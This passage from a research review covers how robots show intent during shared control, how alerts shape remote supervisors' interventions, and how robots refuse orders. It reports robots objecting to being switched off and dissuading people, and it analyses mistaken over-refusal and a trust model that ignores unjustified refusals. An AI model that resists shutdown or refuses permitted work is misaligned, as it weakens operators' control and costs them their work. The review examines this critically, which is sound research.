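Notice can also let operators know that they do not need to act. Remote operators of automated vehicles monitor them and step in when one needs help. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, designed an interface that showed these operators how likely a vehicle was to need an intervention and included a visual alert about the state of the system. Operators intervened more without the alert, and Bogg and Birrell conclude that the alert reduced unnecessary interventions.

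This is close to a direct test of notice, since it examines what people do with and without a particular piece of information. However, the vehicles were driving themselves, so they were not deviating from the operators' commands. As at the pipe, the operators faced the question of whether an unresponsive machine was dealing with a problem or was itself the problem. A message that answers this question removes one reason to intervene.

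Fewer interventions are an improvement only if operators still make the necessary ones. Suppose vehicles stop 100 times in a day and need help in 10 of those cases. Without an alert, operators intervene 40 times, including all 10 times help is needed. With an alert, they intervene 15 times, but only 8 of those interventions are necessary. The alert reduces unnecessary interventions from 30 to 7 but leaves two vehicles without help. Operators are better off with the alert if a neglected vehicle merely arrives late, but not if it is standing on a railway crossing.

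The difference between prediction and handing over control also matters here. Operators who use the alert to judge each stop will still notice when it conflicts with the vehicle's camera feed. Operators who have stopped watching the feed will intervene just as rarely while the alert is correct, so their reliance on it will show only when it is wrong.

### Briefings before the drive

When a message appears during the drive, operators have to divide their attention between it and everything else on the screen. An instructor can instead explain the robot's behaviour beforehand, when operators have time to ask questions, but operators then have to remember the explanation and recognise when it applies.

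Several experiments on shared control, including those by Nikolaidis and colleagues and by Takayama and colleagues, included a briefing without testing its effect. In the experiment by Broad and colleagues, drivers did not know how the controller would help, and some tested its limits. Researchers could find out why by briefing a random half of the drivers. If drivers test the limits to learn when the controller will step in, telling them should make them do it less. If they do it because they trust the controller to save them, the same briefing might encourage them, since they would know exactly how much risk they could take.

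A briefing can also create an expectation that the robot then violates. People who used Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas's handheld robot had heard that it would try to help, but it worked against them. They might have been less frustrated if they had expected the robot to deviate sometimes, or they might have been just as frustrated, because knowing that the robot's tip will move away doesn't make it easier to reach the right block.

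## Experiments on showing the robot's intent during shared control

In shared control, the robot estimates the operator's goal throughout the task and steers towards its current estimate. A briefing can't tell operators which of two bottles the robot is heading for at a given moment. Operators who can't see the estimate may keep pushing after the robot has chosen the right bottle, or notice too late that it has chosen the wrong one.

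Several research groups have therefore added a signal of the robot's intent that continues for as long as the operator and robot are both steering. This gives operators more to attend to and may push them towards the robot's plan. Some signals also change how the robot moves, which makes it hard to tell whether operators did better because they knew more about its plan or because it helped them more.

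### How the signals work

In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020), people wore an augmented-reality headset, which adds virtual objects to the wearer's view of the real scene. When the assistance program gave one object a probability above 50 per cent, a sphere appeared around it. Some people also saw virtual copies of the robot's gripper along the program's planned path.

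A robot can also signal its guess by the way it moves. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, an arm on the shortest path to the tissue could be going to either. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, programmed an arm to prefer movements that fit its guess and no other object. If the guess is the tissue, the program scores each possible movement like this:

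clarity = log(probability of the movement if the goal is the tissue) − log(probability of the movement if the goal is the cup)

Suppose a straight movement has a probability of 0.30 for the tissue and 0.25 for the cup, which gives a clarity of 0.18. A movement that swings wide of the cup might have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, which gives a clarity of 1.39. The program weighs clarity against progress towards the goal, so a higher weight on clarity produces a wider swing. An operator who recognises the swing can let go of the joystick, and the arm finishes by itself. In tests with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm, people understood the robot's guess better and steered less than with ordinary assistance.

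The operator can also feel the robot's intent through a motorised joystick. Mbanisi and Gennert (2022), in *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots*, calculated a safe velocity for a robot driving among pedestrians. The joystick then pushed the driver's hand towards the safe velocity, with a force proportional to how far the driver's command differed from it. Designers can set the force low enough for the driver to overcome easily, or high enough that the robot effectively decides the velocity.

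The force can also depend on distance. Boulay, Vulliez and Daney (2026), in *Selecting haptic guidance models in teleoperation*, compared three common versions. The first acts like a spring attached to the planned path. When the robot is 2 centimetres off the path, the operator feels 12 newtons, about the weight of a 1.2-kilogram bag. The second acts like a tube, with no force within 8 centimetres of the path and a steep rise beyond that. The third pulls towards the goal and pushes away from obstacles. With the spring, the operator can always feel where the path is but meets resistance whenever the robot leaves it. The tube allows free movement inside it, but the operator can't feel there where the robot would go.

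### Showing the guess without changing the assistance

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* provides the cleanest evidence that a signal changes how people steer, because the researchers kept the assistance program fixed and varied only the feedback. The sparse visual version showed a box on a tablet around the object the robot predicted was the goal. The rich visual version showed boxes around all the objects, each with a name, a confidence score and a colour from red to green. In the sparse spoken version, a voice named the new object whenever the prediction changed. In the rich spoken version, it named every object with a confidence above 40 per cent, which meant two at most.

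The 25 participants used each version in two tasks. They put bottles and condiments on two shelves, and they sorted three items from a cluttered table into recycling bins. They also did both tasks with the assistance but no feedback and with no assistance.

All four kinds of feedback significantly increased the share of time the robot's guess matched the object the task called for, and significantly reduced the number of times the guess changed. The four kinds did not differ significantly from one another on either measure.

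The guessing program was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from the way people used the joystick. They probably corrected wrong guesses sooner when they could see them, and after seeing a right guess they may have stopped making movements that made the program's guesses worse. Unlike most of the other experiments, this one can show that information alone caused operators to adapt.

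However, the paper treats each change in the robot's guess as a corrective input from the user and doesn't count the joystick pushes themselves. The guess would also have stayed steady if someone let go of the joystick once the box was on the right object. Neither measure shows whether people finished sooner.

Brooks and Szafir directly studied when users let go of the controls. They divided 27 people into three groups, who saw the sphere, the sphere and the path, or neither. Everyone picked up four objects at each of three assistance weights (0.25, 0.5 and 0.99), and the researchers measured how much of each successful grasp passed without user input.

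| Signal | Time without input | Predictability rating (out of 5) | Usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.2 | 63 |
| Sphere around the goal | 39% | 2.3 | 65 |
| Sphere and path | 58% | 3.2 | 77 |

Only the sphere and path together made a significant difference, and only to the time without input and the predictability rating. The differences in usability could be due to chance.

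Showing the goal was enough in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* but not in this experiment. The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. A person only needs to know the robot's guess to correct it, but before letting go of the joystick they also have to accept how the arm is moving. Brooks and Szafir give the example of an arm that first moves away from the object because one of its joints has reached its limit. A sphere marking the goal shows the person that the robot has the right object, but not why the arm is moving away from it.

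More time without input could also mean that people had stopped checking the path. Brooks and Szafir could have tested this by sometimes displaying a path that would knock something over.

### How much to show

After each task, the participants in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* chose their favourite of the six versions. They liked seeing the full set of confidence scores in one task and mostly avoided it in the other. In principle, the full set should help operators more than a single box, because it also shows how close the robot is to changing its guess.

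| Version | Shelving: people who preferred it | Sorting: people who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 1 | 2 |
| Assistance without feedback | 2 | 1 |
| Spoken, sparse | 3 | 4 |
| Spoken, rich | 0 | 2 |
| Visual, sparse | 6 | 12 |
| Visual, rich | 13 | 4 |

One participant liked the confidence scores during shelving but said of the cluttered sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers". The rich spoken version was the least popular form of feedback in both tasks. Another participant called it "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". A voice is harder to ignore than numbers on a tablet because it continues while the person is trying to steer, and it speaks most often when the robot keeps changing its guess. Some people preferred the brief spoken version because they could keep their eyes on the objects.

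Trust didn't rise with the amount of information either. In the sorting task, only the single box had a significant effect, raising the average trust rating from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. In the shelving task, the single box again produced the largest rise, from 4.40 to 5.28, but no version had a significant effect.

These results support the objection that signals add load, but mainly for rich signals in cluttered scenes and long spoken signals. Only three of the 25 people in each task preferred a version without feedback. Even the rich spoken version improved the match between the robot's guess and the goal, so people could apparently use information they found unpleasant. A tiring signal might do more harm over a working day than in a session of about 75 minutes.

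### When the goal changes midway

A signal should be most useful when operators change their minds, since the robot will go on helping them towards the old goal for a while. Chen and colleagues tested this with a signal that changes how readily the arm moves. Their program measures its confidence by the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest goals, so 60 per cent for a pen and 25 per cent for an eraser give a confidence of 0.35. When confidence is below a set threshold, the program slows the arm by an amount that depends on direction:

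resistance = 2 − *s* × cos(angle between the operator's command and the robot's intended direction)

The value of *s* rises with confidence. If *s* is 1, the resistance is 1 when the operator steers the way the robot intends, 2 at right angles to it and 3 in the opposite direction. With the experiment's settings, an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second would meet a drag of 1, 2 or 3 newtons.

When confidence is above the threshold, the minus sign becomes a plus, and the result sets the strength of a virtual spring that pulls the arm towards the position specified by the blended command. The arm then responds quickly to commands that fit the robot's guess and slowly to others. Operators using a gamepad can notice this only by watching the arm. The participants also used a haptic device, which can push back against the hand.

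A second part of the guidance deals with singularities, which are positions where an arm can no longer move in certain directions and may behave unpredictably. Operators may not see this danger. The guidance first resists movement towards a singularity and then, if the arm gets very close, steers it away. This is closer to intelligent disobedience than the rest of the experiment, because the robot has information that the operator lacks.

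Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, used the arm to pick up stationery from a desk. They worked with no assistance, with assistance alone, and with assistance plus guidance, in counterbalanced order. They kept the same target object throughout the first scenario, switched to another object once in the second, and switched and then went back in the third. A sound signaled them to switch when the arm crossed an invisible line, so participants were following instructions even in the third scenario, which was meant to represent indecision.

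Chen and colleagues measured disagreement as follows:

disagreement = 1 − average cosine of the angle between the operator's command and the robot's command

Disagreement is 0 if the two commands always point the same way, 1 if they are always at right angles and 2 if they are always opposed. The formula compares the commands directly, so the arbitration weight doesn't distort the result. But very different patterns can produce the same average. If the commands match for 30 seconds and are directly opposed for 10, disagreement is 0.5, the same as if they had been 60 degrees apart throughout. The formula also doesn't account for how hard the operator pushes.

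Compared with no assistance, assistance alone shortened the task but did not noticeably reduce disagreement, and in the third scenario disagreement was higher. Adding guidance significantly reduced disagreement compared with both other conditions. It also made people faster still and kept the arm further from singularities.

Chen and colleagues conclude that assistance without communication can make misunderstandings worse when goals change. This is plausible, because an operator who turns towards a new object while the arm drifts towards the old one has to work out what is wrong. But the explanation may be more mechanical. After a switch, the assistance could carry the arm further towards the old object, increasing the angle between the two commands until the program revised its guess, even if the operator understood what was happening.

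It is also unclear why guidance helped. The guidance force acts on the arm, so it both informs operators and steers for them. It can't lower the disagreement score directly because the formula compares commands, which suggests that people did steer differently. However, they may have just followed the direction in which the arm moved more easily. A useful control condition would set *s* to 0, which would keep the resistance and the spring but make them the same in every direction. If disagreement stayed high, the directional information probably caused the improvement.

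The questionnaires don't settle this. People gave guidance higher ratings on items such as "I was able to understand the robot's cues", but the other two conditions had no deliberate cues to understand. In interviews afterwards, ten of the twelve preferred guidance, one assistance alone and one no assistance. Seven preferred the haptic device for its physical feedback, and five preferred the gamepad because it was simpler and familiar from games. All three novices chose guidance with the haptic device. These preferences are strong, but the group was small, and people can like an arm that is easier to steer without knowing why.

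### Informing operators or pushing them

Mbanisi and Gennert separated the two more clearly by presenting the same advice as a force, a picture or both. Fifteen people drove a simulated telepresence robot through a hall full of moving pedestrians. The picture was either a suggested path on the camera image or bars at the sides of the screen that showed how far to steer.

Participants said they understood the robot's intentions better from the suggested path (5.8 out of 7) than from the force alone (3.7). Thirteen of the 15 ranked the force alone as the hardest version to understand, and 11 liked it least. Some couldn't tell what the force was meant to make them do. Participants also felt less in control with the force alone (4.8 out of 7) than with the suggested path (6.3) or when driving without assistance (6.5), although the pairwise differences were only marginally significant.

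A force may work better in Chen and colleagues' task because the robot's intention there is simple. With three objects on a desk, resistance in one direction is a fairly good clue to which one the robot has picked. In a crowd, the safe direction keeps changing, and the driver can't tell from a push to the left whether to expect a pedestrian, a table or a push back to the right. Still, six people liked the combination of force and path best, and one said the force "pushed you a little when a person is behind you".

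None of the signals significantly changed driving time, path length or the gap between the driver's command and the program's. People had been confident they could drive without help, so there may have been little to improve. With only 15 people and six conditions, the experiment could also have missed real differences.

A displayed path can also influence operators too much if they copy it without looking at anything else. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) reports that inexperienced operators with a reference path to follow succeeded in fewer than half of their first two runs, and suggests that they may have concentrated on imitating the path instead of avoiding risks. Their movements were an average of 218 millimetres shorter with guidance that had several waypoints, but the guided runs always came after the unguided ones, so practice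 may explain part of the difference.

Boulay and colleagues tested bad guidance in two of their six scenarios, where the guide ignored obstacles between the robot and the plant that the operator had to photograph. Across all the scenarios, none of the three kinds of force was best for their 20 participants. The spring force worked best in cluttered spaces, and the force that pulled towards the goal worked best in open ones but was risky near obstacles.

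They also found that the strength of the guiding force correlated with people's ratings of comfort and trust, and they suggest using it to monitor the interaction. The force would be a convenient continuous measure of opposition between operator and robot, but an operator who leaves the path to avoid a real obstacle feels the same force as one who leaves it out of distrust. A designer who tried to minimise the force might therefore discourage justified corrections.

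### Help that responds to frustration

The signals described so far accompany assistance that is always on. Other robots take over only at certain moments, and operators then need to notice that the robot has taken control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested two rules for when the robot should take over. Thirty people used two hand-held control arms to operate two robot arms. Ten had no help, ten got help according to a geometric rule, and ten got help when a program estimated that they were frustrated, stressed, tired or sad. The program used video of the face, pulse, breathing and arm movements, and it triggered help after one second of continuous evidence.

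When help began, a message appeared on the screen and the robot took over one of its arms, while the operator kept control of the other. The matching control arm also moved in the operator's hand as a further sign that the robot had taken over. Afterwards, the operators watched recordings of themselves and labelled how they had felt at selected moments. In the table, "productive" means focused or happy, and "adverse" means frustrated, stressed, tired or sad.

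| | No help | Geometric rule | Estimated feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive moments | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Adverse moments | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Mental workload in the first task (0–10) | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Feeling of overall control (0–10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Share of the hardest task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |

Liang and colleagues report that help based on feelings increased productive states by up to 39.7 per cent relative to the group without help, or 22.5 percentage points. Compared with the geometric rule, the gain was 7.8 points, and the share of adverse moments was slightly higher. The group with the most productive moments also completed the least of the hardest task, putting test tubes into a rack. Someone struggling with a robot may be very focused, so focus does not necessarily mean good performance.

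With ten people per group, the experiment was likely to detect only very large differences (about 1.3 standard deviations or more). Liang and colleagues report only descriptive statistics, such as averages, and no significance tests. Each person was in only one group, so a few unusually cheerful or skilled people could have produced any of the differences in the table. The experiment therefore can't show which rule is better, or whether either is better than no help.

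It is also a weak test of responding to feelings, because the program identified the right one of seven states only 26 per cent of the time. Most of the labels were "focused", so always guessing "focused" would have scored higher. The help may often have come at moments unrelated to frustration.

The small groups are less of a problem for Liang and colleagues' observations. Some people concentrated so hard on the camera image that they overlooked the on-screen messages, and minor conflicts followed when the robot took over unexpectedly. The higher workload ratings in the first task are consistent with this, though they may be due to chance. Operators who are looking at the gripper may not notice a message elsewhere on the screen, and a moving control arm may alert them too late to prevent a conflict.

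### Supervising instead of steering

People who supervise automated vehicles have to judge from a screen whether a vehicle needs help, often while watching several others. An operator who is steering gives commands all the time and soon sees or feels how the robot responds. A supervisor gives no commands until they decide to step in, so before then there is no disagreement to measure and no force to feel through a joystick.

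In the experiment by Bogg and Birrell, 24 people monitored videos from three, five, seven or nine vehicles for 15 minutes at a time. They could call in an imaginary remote driver when a vehicle seemed stuck. Each video had a coloured border, a timer that ran while the vehicle was stationary and a message giving the reason for the stop. After ten seconds the border turned amber, which people had learned meant the stop was probably temporary. In one long stop per trial, the researchers left the colour unchanged.

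People intervened more often without the amber alert, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to overlook more stuck vehicles. The increase was significant both when the vehicle needed no help (p = 0.002) and when the researchers had designed the stop to prompt an intervention (p = 0.004), so the alert also reduced interventions that might have been needed.

People may have intervened because the missing alert made the display seem faulty. The border presumably stayed green, the colour for a moving vehicle, while the timer next to it showed that the vehicle had stopped. The experiment therefore shows how people react when an expected alert doesn't appear, and supervisors who had never received alerts might behave differently.

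Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of all unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. This took 45 seconds on average, and the forward-facing camera didn't show it. One participant said they began to doubt that the stop was deliberate as time passed without new information. Several participants suggested adding a camera inside the vehicle or more messages.

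The messages had the strongest influence. People helped 92 per cent of the time when a message asked for help, and left the vehicle alone 94 per cent of the time when it didn't. Bogg and Birrell recommend that vehicles confirm when everything is going as expected and withhold that message when they are unsure. This works only if the vehicle can tell whether things are going as expected. If it mistook a breakdown for a routine stop, it would send the reassuring message, and the supervisor would probably wait.

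## Experiments and surveys on spoken refusals

A robot that speaks can explain why it refuses an order and respond to the operator's reply. The operator can ask a question, supply a missing fact, argue or lie, which a joystick doesn't allow. Live experiments have measured how often people drop an order after a robot objects, but those robots appealed to sympathy and nobody was in danger. Evidence on refusals for safety reasons comes mainly from surveys, in which people judge a robot they don't have to work with.

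### How a robot decides to reject an order

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz programmed a robot at Tufts University to check each spoken order before carrying it out, as they describe in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (2017). The checks are based on five felicity conditions, the linguistic term for the circumstances that determine whether someone can and should do something. An operator can respond differently depending on which condition fails.

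| Check | An order that fails it | What the operator can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: do I know how to do it? | "Fold the laundry", to a robot with no program for folding | Teach the robot, or use a command it knows |
| Capacity: am I physically able to do it? | Lifting a crate that is too heavy for the robot's arm | Split the load |
| Timing: can I do it right now? | Fetching a tool while the battery is charging | Wait |
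| Obligation: does my role require me to obey this person? | A passer-by tells a care robot to leave a sleeping woman and buy a pizza | Find someone with the authority to give the order |
| Permissibility: would it break a rule or cause needless damage? | A passenger tells a car to speed up on black ice | Remove the hazard, drop the order or insist |

The pizza and the icy road are Briggs and Scheutz's own examples. An operator who hears only "no" has to guess which check failed.

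Briggs and Scheutz tested the checks on a Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall, which stood near the edge of a table. A person ordered it to walk forward. The order passed the first four checks because the robot knew how to walk, had working legs, wasn't busy, and had to obey this person. It failed the fifth because the robot's sonar detected no surface ahead, so walking forward would have caused a damaging fall. The robot replied that it couldn't comply because there was "no support ahead".

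The person repeated the order, which gave the robot no new information, and the robot answered that it was unsafe. The person then promised to catch the robot, and the robot said "Okay". When the person gave the order a third time, the robot went through the checks again. The order passed because the robot now had a reason to expect a safe landing, and it stepped off the table into the person's arms.

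When the robot gave its reason, the person learned which problem to solve and also what to say to get past the refusal. The robot had no way to check the person's promise. Briggs and Scheutz call the robot "credulous" and note that a malicious person could have tricked it into falling. They also imagine a disgruntled employee who knows the limits of a factory robot's sensors and exploits them to cause damage that looks like a malfunction.

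Operators in a hurry might mislead a robot without meaning any harm. If a robot stops at a pipe, an operator who thinks its sensor is dirty might say "I've moved it" to get the robot going. The robot could check that claim, because its range sensor would still detect the pipe, but it couldn't check a promise, such as an offer to catch the robot.

### A robot that protests

In an experiment published in 2014, Briggs and Scheutz studied how people react when a robot objects. Adults ordered a Nao robot to knock down three towers of aluminium cans. As each person entered the room, the robot finished building the red tower, raised its arms and said it was very proud of it.

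The robot then obeyed every order from one group, but protested when people in the other group told it to knock down the red tower. The first time, it pointed out that it had just built the tower, and the second time, it said it had worked hard on it. The third time, it knelt, made a sobbing noise and said "Please no!" If the person gave the order a fourth time, the robot walked slowly to the tower and knocked it down.

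Everyone in the group without protests had the robot knock down the red tower. In the group with protests, 12 of the 23 people left it standing, the two researchers report in Scientific American. With so few people, the true proportion who would leave it standing could be anywhere from about a third to 70 per cent, but the difference between the groups makes it very likely that the protests changed what people did.

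Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object* (2015), tested whether the robot's voice was responsible for the effect of its protests. They repeated the experiment with 42 students. Half heard the protests, and the other half read them on a laptop that beeped at each message. The written version replaced the sobbing with a crying emoticon, though the robot still knelt. Earlier experiments had found a similar effect when the robot objected on behalf of another robot, and when a Roomba Create, which looks like a robotic vacuum cleaner, replaced the Nao.

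| Protest | People | Had the red tower knocked down | Left it standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken, 2014 | 23 | 11 | 12 |
| Spoken, 2015 | 21 | 13 | 8 |
| Written, 2015 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Across the three groups, 34 people persisted and 31 didn't. The difference between speech and writing in 2015 was not significant (p = 0.536). Based on a further statistical analysis, Briggs and colleagues suggest that speech may be slightly more dissuasive, but in their counts more people persisted when the robot used speech (62 per cent) than when it used writing (48 per cent). It seems a robot can dissuade people without speaking.

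Many people also hesitated before they decided. In the 2015 experiment, 29 of the 42 people turned to another tower after the robot protested. Of these, 13 later returned and had the robot knock down the red tower, while 16 left it alone. Counting all 29 as having given up would therefore greatly overestimate how many did.

It is less clear what dissuaded people. Briggs and colleagues think the robot's justification mattered, but they acknowledge that no group met a robot that refused without giving one. The robot also showed distress. The researchers asked people why they had left a tower standing. Of the six who answered in the spoken group, four cited the robot's emotional display and two cited its reluctance. In the written group, ten of eleven cited its reluctance and one cited its crying posture. These answers suggest that people responded to what the robot seemed to want, not necessarily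 that they found its reason convincing.

The protests also differ from intelligent disobedience, because the robot had no information that the person lacked and was not protecting anyone. In the 2015 version, people could also give in, spare the red tower and still complete the task, because they had to knock down only one tower, although they heard that more would be better. By contrast, an operator who has to inspect the room beyond the pipe can't do the job by going somewhere else.

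A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, so the checklist played no part in its protests. The script also had it give in at the fourth order. Someone who dealt with such a robot every day would probably learn to repeat each order four times, but each person in these experiments took part in only one short session.

### Objecting to the off switch

An operator who can't get a robot to obey may switch it off. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 85 people interacted with a robot and then chose whether to switch it off. The robot behaved either socially, imitating a human, or functionally, like a machine. It then either objected to being switched off or stayed silent. Each person experienced one of the four combinations.

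People were more likely to leave the robot on if it objected to being switched off. They hesitated longest when the robot objected after behaving like a machine, which Horstmann and colleagues had not expected. Perhaps the objection was more surprising from a robot that had shown no sign of having wishes, and people needed time to make sense of it. A long pause may therefore indicate confusion rather than sympathy.

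This result is worrying for operators, because the off switch is their last resort when a robot wrongly refuses a command. A robot that pleads to stay on could delay them or stop them from using the switch. Leaving the robot running did no harm in the laboratory, and people might ignore the same plea if the robot were about to hit someone. But they might still hesitate for a second or two, which could be too long.

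Some objections to a shutdown are warnings rather than pleas. For example, a robot holding a heavy crate over someone might say that it will drop the crate if it loses power. The experiment doesn't show how people respond to such warnings.

### Matching the refusal to the request

The wording of a refusal can offend the operator or fail to get the message across. *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, a doctoral thesis by Mott (2024), examined how harsh a refusal should be. In the scenario, Sam and Riley are building a circuit with a robot's help. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot for something improper.

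Mott used four requests, in which Riley asks the robot to share the code Sam needs to collect his pay, falsify the team's completion time, agree that Sam is unqualified, or play a prank on Sam by pretending not to recognise him. The robot has four possible replies, based on a theory of how people soften criticism.

Thirty-one people played Riley in person, with a laptop prompting them to make each request, and rated all 16 combinations of request and reply. Another 200 people watched videos online and rated four combinations each. The table shows the in-person participants' average ratings. Harshness is rated from 1 to 7. On the scale for how well the reply matched the request, 4 is ideal, lower scores mean the reply was too polite, and higher scores mean it was too harsh.

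| Reply | What the robot says | Harshness | Match with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | The request is wrong and unacceptable | 4.95 | 4.02 |
| Familiar | Calls Riley "friend" and asks if Riley is trying to get the team into trouble | 3.27 | 3.30 |
| Vague | Is surprised that Riley asked | 2.93 | 2.89 |
| Formal | Apologises and says that its duty is to remind Riley of how the team behaves | 2.19 | 2.77 |

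The blunt reply matched the requests best on average, but the average hides differences between them. Across all four replies, the match score was 2.70 for the pay code and 3.93 for the prank. Mott found strong evidence that the request and the reply affected this score independently. It is therefore possible to estimate the score for a particular combination by adding the reply's average to the request's average and subtracting the overall average of 3.25:

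blunt reply to the pay-code request ≈ 4.02 + 2.70 − 3.25 = 3.47

blunt reply to the prank ≈ 4.02 + 3.93 − 3.25 = 4.70

By this estimate, the blunt reply is slightly too polite for the pay-code request and slightly too harsh for the prank. The familiar reply's estimated score for the prank is 3.98, almost a perfect match.

Mott nevertheless recommends that robots avoid familiar and vague replies and instead adjust their harshness within direct and formal language, an approach Mott calls "bounded proportionality". The theory predicted that people would find the vague reply gentlest, but they found the formal one more polite. Mott suggests that the robot's voice and face could not convey the necessary lightness.

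The vague reply also has a practical drawback. It doesn't contain a refusal, so an operator can't tell whether the robot is about to comply and may repeat the order, reword it or wait. More broadly, some participants questioned whether robots should monitor and rebuke people at all, which suggests that an operator could accept a refusal but still resent being rebuked.

### Obedient and disobedient warehouse robots

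The requests in Mott's study were improper, and the person making them presumably knew it. Operators more often give a bad order because they have missed something. In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) tested the refusal of such an order in a vignette study. They recruited 60 volunteers from two US Navy research centres and analysed answers from the 55 who passed at least three of four attention checks.

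The participants read about two warehouse robots that took orders from a remote worker. Both robots put a first pallet in an empty area. The worker then told each to put another pallet in a spot in front of an emergency exit. One robot said "Okay" and blocked the exit. The other refused, explaining that this would violate safety regulations. The participants then rated both robots on three trust questionnaires and one further question.

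| Measure | Obedient robot | Refusing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and competent (0–5) | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Ethical, transparent and benevolent (0–5) | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Willingness to rely on the robot (1–7) | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| General trust (11-point scale) | 8.63 | 9.63 |
| Trustworthy (one question, 0–5) | 2.84 | 3.75 |

The refusing robot scored significantly higher on every measure, but participants' willingness to rely on it was only just above the middle of the scale. They also wanted a good way to monitor both robots' decisions, to almost exactly the same degree, so they might not have left the refusing robot unsupervised even though they preferred it.

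Some items favoured the obedient robot. Participants rated it about two points higher for performing exactly as instructed, which it did by definition. They also rated it 0.76 points more predictable. Predictability ratings varied so much that with 55 people this difference could easily be due to chance, but Briggs and Wasylyshyn report a similar "predictability penalty" from an earlier study, which makes a small penalty more plausible.

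The refusing robot's largest advantages were in providing appropriate information (4.16 points) and feedback (2.69 points). The obedient robot said only "Okay", so it is hard to tell whether people valued the refusal or the information that came with it. A third robot that obeyed but warned the worker about the exit would help separate the two, as would a fourth that refused without giving a reason.

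### Refusals that offer an alternative

A justified refusal still leaves the operator with an unfinished task, so a robot can also suggest another way to finish it, for example by offering to put the pallet on the other side of the stack. *When Robots Say No* included such replies in a survey of 54 participants, mostly young people in Ukraine. Each participant read ten scenarios in which someone gave a robot a clearly risky order. For each scenario, they saw one of three responses at random and rated it from 1 to 7.

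In one scenario, a supervisor asks the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot lifts the crate anyway, says it is worried that someone could get hurt, or says it can't lift the crate safely but can bring a dolly. Across all scenarios, mean trust was 2.84 for unsafe compliance, 6.11 for the refusal that expressed concern and 6.20 for the one that proposed an alternative.

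Both refusals scored far better than compliance, but the two differed by only 0.09. Participants judged the proposal safest and the expression of concern most empathic. No participant saw a plain refusal, so the survey can't show how much the concern or the proposal added to one. Compliance was also unlikely to score well, because the robot that complied was doing something obviously dangerous.

In *Beyond Justification*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2026) focus on refusals that include "constructive elaborations" as well as a reason. In the subtitle, they claim only that such refusals "may improve" trustworthiness ratings. The practical benefit is clearer, since a good proposal gives the operator something to do next. But an operator may accept a bad proposal just to get on with the work, and a trustworthiness rating wouldn't show that.

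### Whether ratings predict behaviour

The live experiments give some reason to doubt that people's feelings about a refusal predict what they do next. Most people who heard the robot protest said they were uncomfortable ordering it to knock down the red tower. Briggs and Scheutz were surprised to find that how uncomfortable people felt had little to do with whether they left the tower standing. In the switch-off experiment, people liked the functional robot less than the social one, yet they hesitated longest when the functional robot objected. Neither result concerns trust, so the evidence is indirect.

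People may also judge a refusal differently when it is aimed at them. In Mott's study, people who made the requests themselves rated the blunt reply 4.95 for harshness, while those who watched videos online rated it 3.83. The two groups' ratings of the other three replies differed by no more than 0.2 points, so the online group was not more lenient overall. The groups differed in age and background, which could also explain the gap. Even the in-person participants made their requests because a laptop told them to, and they lost nothing when the robot refused.

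Readers of vignettes may also know things that an operator doesn't. Participants in the warehouse survey read that the pallet would block an emergency exit, so they could see that the refusal was right. The remote worker might have seen only an empty patch of floor. Briggs and Wasylyshyn cite a study by Malle and Phillips in which trust in a robot depended on whether its decision matched the rater's own moral view. An operator who can't see the hazard may disagree with a refusal that a well-informed reader approves of.

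In both surveys, every refusal was also justified. Real robots will make mistakes, and if dangerous orders are rare, most refusals may be mistaken even when the robot is fairly accurate. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 orders would cause harm. The robot correctly refuses 18 of them, but it also refuses 49 of the 980 safe orders (5 per cent), so 73 per cent of its 67 refusals are wrong. If each wrong refusal delays the operator by five minutes, the operator loses about four hours per 1,000 orders. An operator with that experience might start insisting out of habit, including in the 18 cases where the robot is right.

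Briggs and Wasylyshyn recognise this problem. They suggest that the extra trust a robot gains from a well-judged refusal may sit on a "precarious peak", and that mistakes could leave it less trusted than a robot that always obeys. When the paper appeared, they were collecting data on robots that miss hazards or refuse without good reason.

*When Robots Say No* shows how these gaps can carry over into the design of robots. Its authors used the survey ratings to build a simulated person, on whom a program can practise refusing. The simulated person's trust changes at each step roughly like this:

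new trust = part of the old trust + bonus for a safe outcome − penalty for an accident + bonus for an explanation

The formula for the simulated person's trust includes no penalty for refusing a safe order. In one comparison, a trained program refused 19.2 times per session. About 78 per cent of those refusals were justified and about four per session were not, yet average trust was 0.98 out of 1. A simple rule that refused any order above a fixed level of risk made only about one unjustified refusal per session, but average trust was 0.26, at least partly because the rule allowed many more accidents. A real operator would probably have minded the four tasks that the trained program blocked without good reason. *When Robots Say No* describes its measures of trust, empathy and blame as proxies for acceptance and cooperation.

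A better test would have the same people rate a refusing robot and then work with it. Researchers could pay them for each completed order, so that a blocked task reduced their earnings, and have the robot make some mistaken refusals. The ratings would be useful predictors if people who gave high ratings checked the robot's reason before insisting, while those who gave low ratings overruled the robot or switched it off without checking.

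### Robots run by language models

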